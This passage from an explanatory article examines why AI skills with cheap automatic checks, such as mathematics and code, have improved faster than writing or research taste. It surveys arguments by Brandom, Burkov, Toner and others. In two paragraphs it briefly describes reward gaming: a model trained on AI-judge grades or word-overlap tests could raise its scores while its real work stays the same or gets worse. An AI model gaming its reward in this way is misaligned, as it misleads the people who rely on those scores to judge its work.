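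Brandom's argument implies that testable skills should keep improving faster than others as long as developers get most of their gains from reinforcement learning. It also implies that how hard a job is for people is a poor guide to how soon AI will do it well. Competition mathematics, for example, is much harder for most people than writing a polite email, but much easier to grade.

### Earlier versions of the idea

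Others had described the gap before Brandom named it. In April 2025 Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, argued that reinforcement learning was "limited only to domains where a reward can be assigned", in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. Burkov listed mathematics, logic and code, and added that the method had recently spread to factual questions that a model answers by running several searches. He advised people with business ideas outside these areas to start collecting their own specialized data, because improvements in general-purpose models would no longer threaten them.

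Burkov's claim is stronger than Brandom's, because he described a boundary beyond which general models would stop being a threat, where Brandom described only a difference in how fast they improve. A startup that took Burkov's advice in 2025 could get into trouble if models improved even moderately fast outside the testable areas, a possibility Brandom's argument allows for.

Toner had also made most of the same points by the spring of 2025, and was more careful about what "testable" means. A question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a particular substance is a matter of fact, but someone has to run an experiment to find out. A poem has no single correct answer, but a computer can easily check whether it is the right length or avoids a forbidden word. Technical work is therefore not always easier to test than writing, since parts of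 an email are testable and large parts of chemistry are not, at least not easily.

### Objections to the explanation

Few people dispute that AI's progress has been uneven in roughly the way Brandom described. Almost a year later, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) wrote in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that progress had been "sharply concentrated in domains that possess a cheap, sound verifier". They have a reason to stress the problem because they propose a remedy, in which models state their reasoning as claims with probabilities attached and training rewards the claims that later prove accurate.

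The cause is more open to dispute. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the best models of 2026 can convert Bun, a large piece of software, into another programming language in a week, but often produce poor work when asked to carry out a novel research project from start to finish. The usual explanation is Brandom's, that good and bad results are easier to tell apart in the first kind of task. But according to the essay, some tasks may seem impossible to check today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the tasks themselves. If so, AI will start to improve quickly at some skills where progress is now slow, once models become better at judging results.

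Developers are already trying to bring this about by having one AI model grade another. This could work even if the grader is no better at the task than the model it grades, because judging is often easier than doing. Toner writes that she is a terrible designer but can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to use this difference for tasks that have no automatic check, and it draws on several earlier attempts to apply reinforcement learning to creative writing. The risk is that the grades won't match what people want. A model trained on them could get much higher grades while its emails stayed the same or got worse.

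Automatic tests have a milder form of the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a test can be cheap and consistent but still easy to exploit. One common method grades a model's answers to search questions by counting the words they share with the correct answer, which can give points for the wrong passage. Mathematics is safer because requiring an exact match with the right answer leaves less room for this. A skill can therefore be fully testable and still improve slowly if the available test measures the wrong thing, which complicates any simple division of skills into testable and untestable.

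*Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, another LessWrong essay, accepts that models have improved steadily at mathematics and coding but lagged at writing and at judging which research is worth doing. It attributes the difference to three factors: how good a model's own sense of quality is, whether exploring new approaches improves that sense faster than mistakes pile up, and how much later training can still change the model. By this account, a better test for emails would only partly help, because the model also needs to develop taste.

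### Mathematics and persuasion

The best support for Brandom's argument has since come from mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By early 2026, the best score was several times higher. Mathematicians can also write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step, so even a long proof can clearly pass or fail.

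This is a weaker test of the forecast than it might seem, because mathematics was already one of the standard examples of a testable skill in 2025, so rapid progress there was easy to predict. The forecast also said that skills without automatic tests should improve more slowly, and a result in one of those skills fits that prediction poorly.

In several experiments, AI changed people's minds more effectively than human persuaders did. Persuasion is much like the email. It depends on tone, timing and what the other person already believes, and a computer can't tell whether an argument has changed someone's mind without involving that person.

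These experiments don't necessarily refute Brandom's argument, for two reasons. First, they compared AI with people, while he was comparing how fast different AI skills improve. A model could have become persuasive mostly by imitating a vast amount of human writing, and then improved slowly. Second, persuasion is easier to score than it looks. Developers can record whether someone donates when asked, or survey people's opinions before and after a conversation. Each score requires a person, so developers can't collect them as easily as test results for code, but they can collect thousands. Even so, anyone who took the gap to mean that AI would stay mediocre at such skills would have been badly wrong.

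A third possibility, more damaging to the argument, is that training on mathematics and code might make models better at other things too. Brandom's 2018 article on self-driving cars had stressed the lack of this ability, known as generalization. Toner found some evidence of it. Models trained on more code had improved at reasoning problems unrelated to code, and reasoning models had learned to notice their mistakes, go back and break a problem into smaller parts, skills that should be useful well beyond mathematics. Her best guess was that developers would find automatic tests for a small share of the tasks people care about, and that generalization would then let them train models for many of the others with small sets of hand-picked examples.

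If she is right, models could become excellent at writing emails without anyone inventing a test for a good email, and the gap would narrow even while reinforcement learning remained the main method. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is happening, because AI companies rarely publish enough about their training. Toner could not work out whether Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, was good because OpenAI had found a way to grade such work automatically or because skills from mathematics and code had carried over. Only the first possibility would fit Brandom's explanation.
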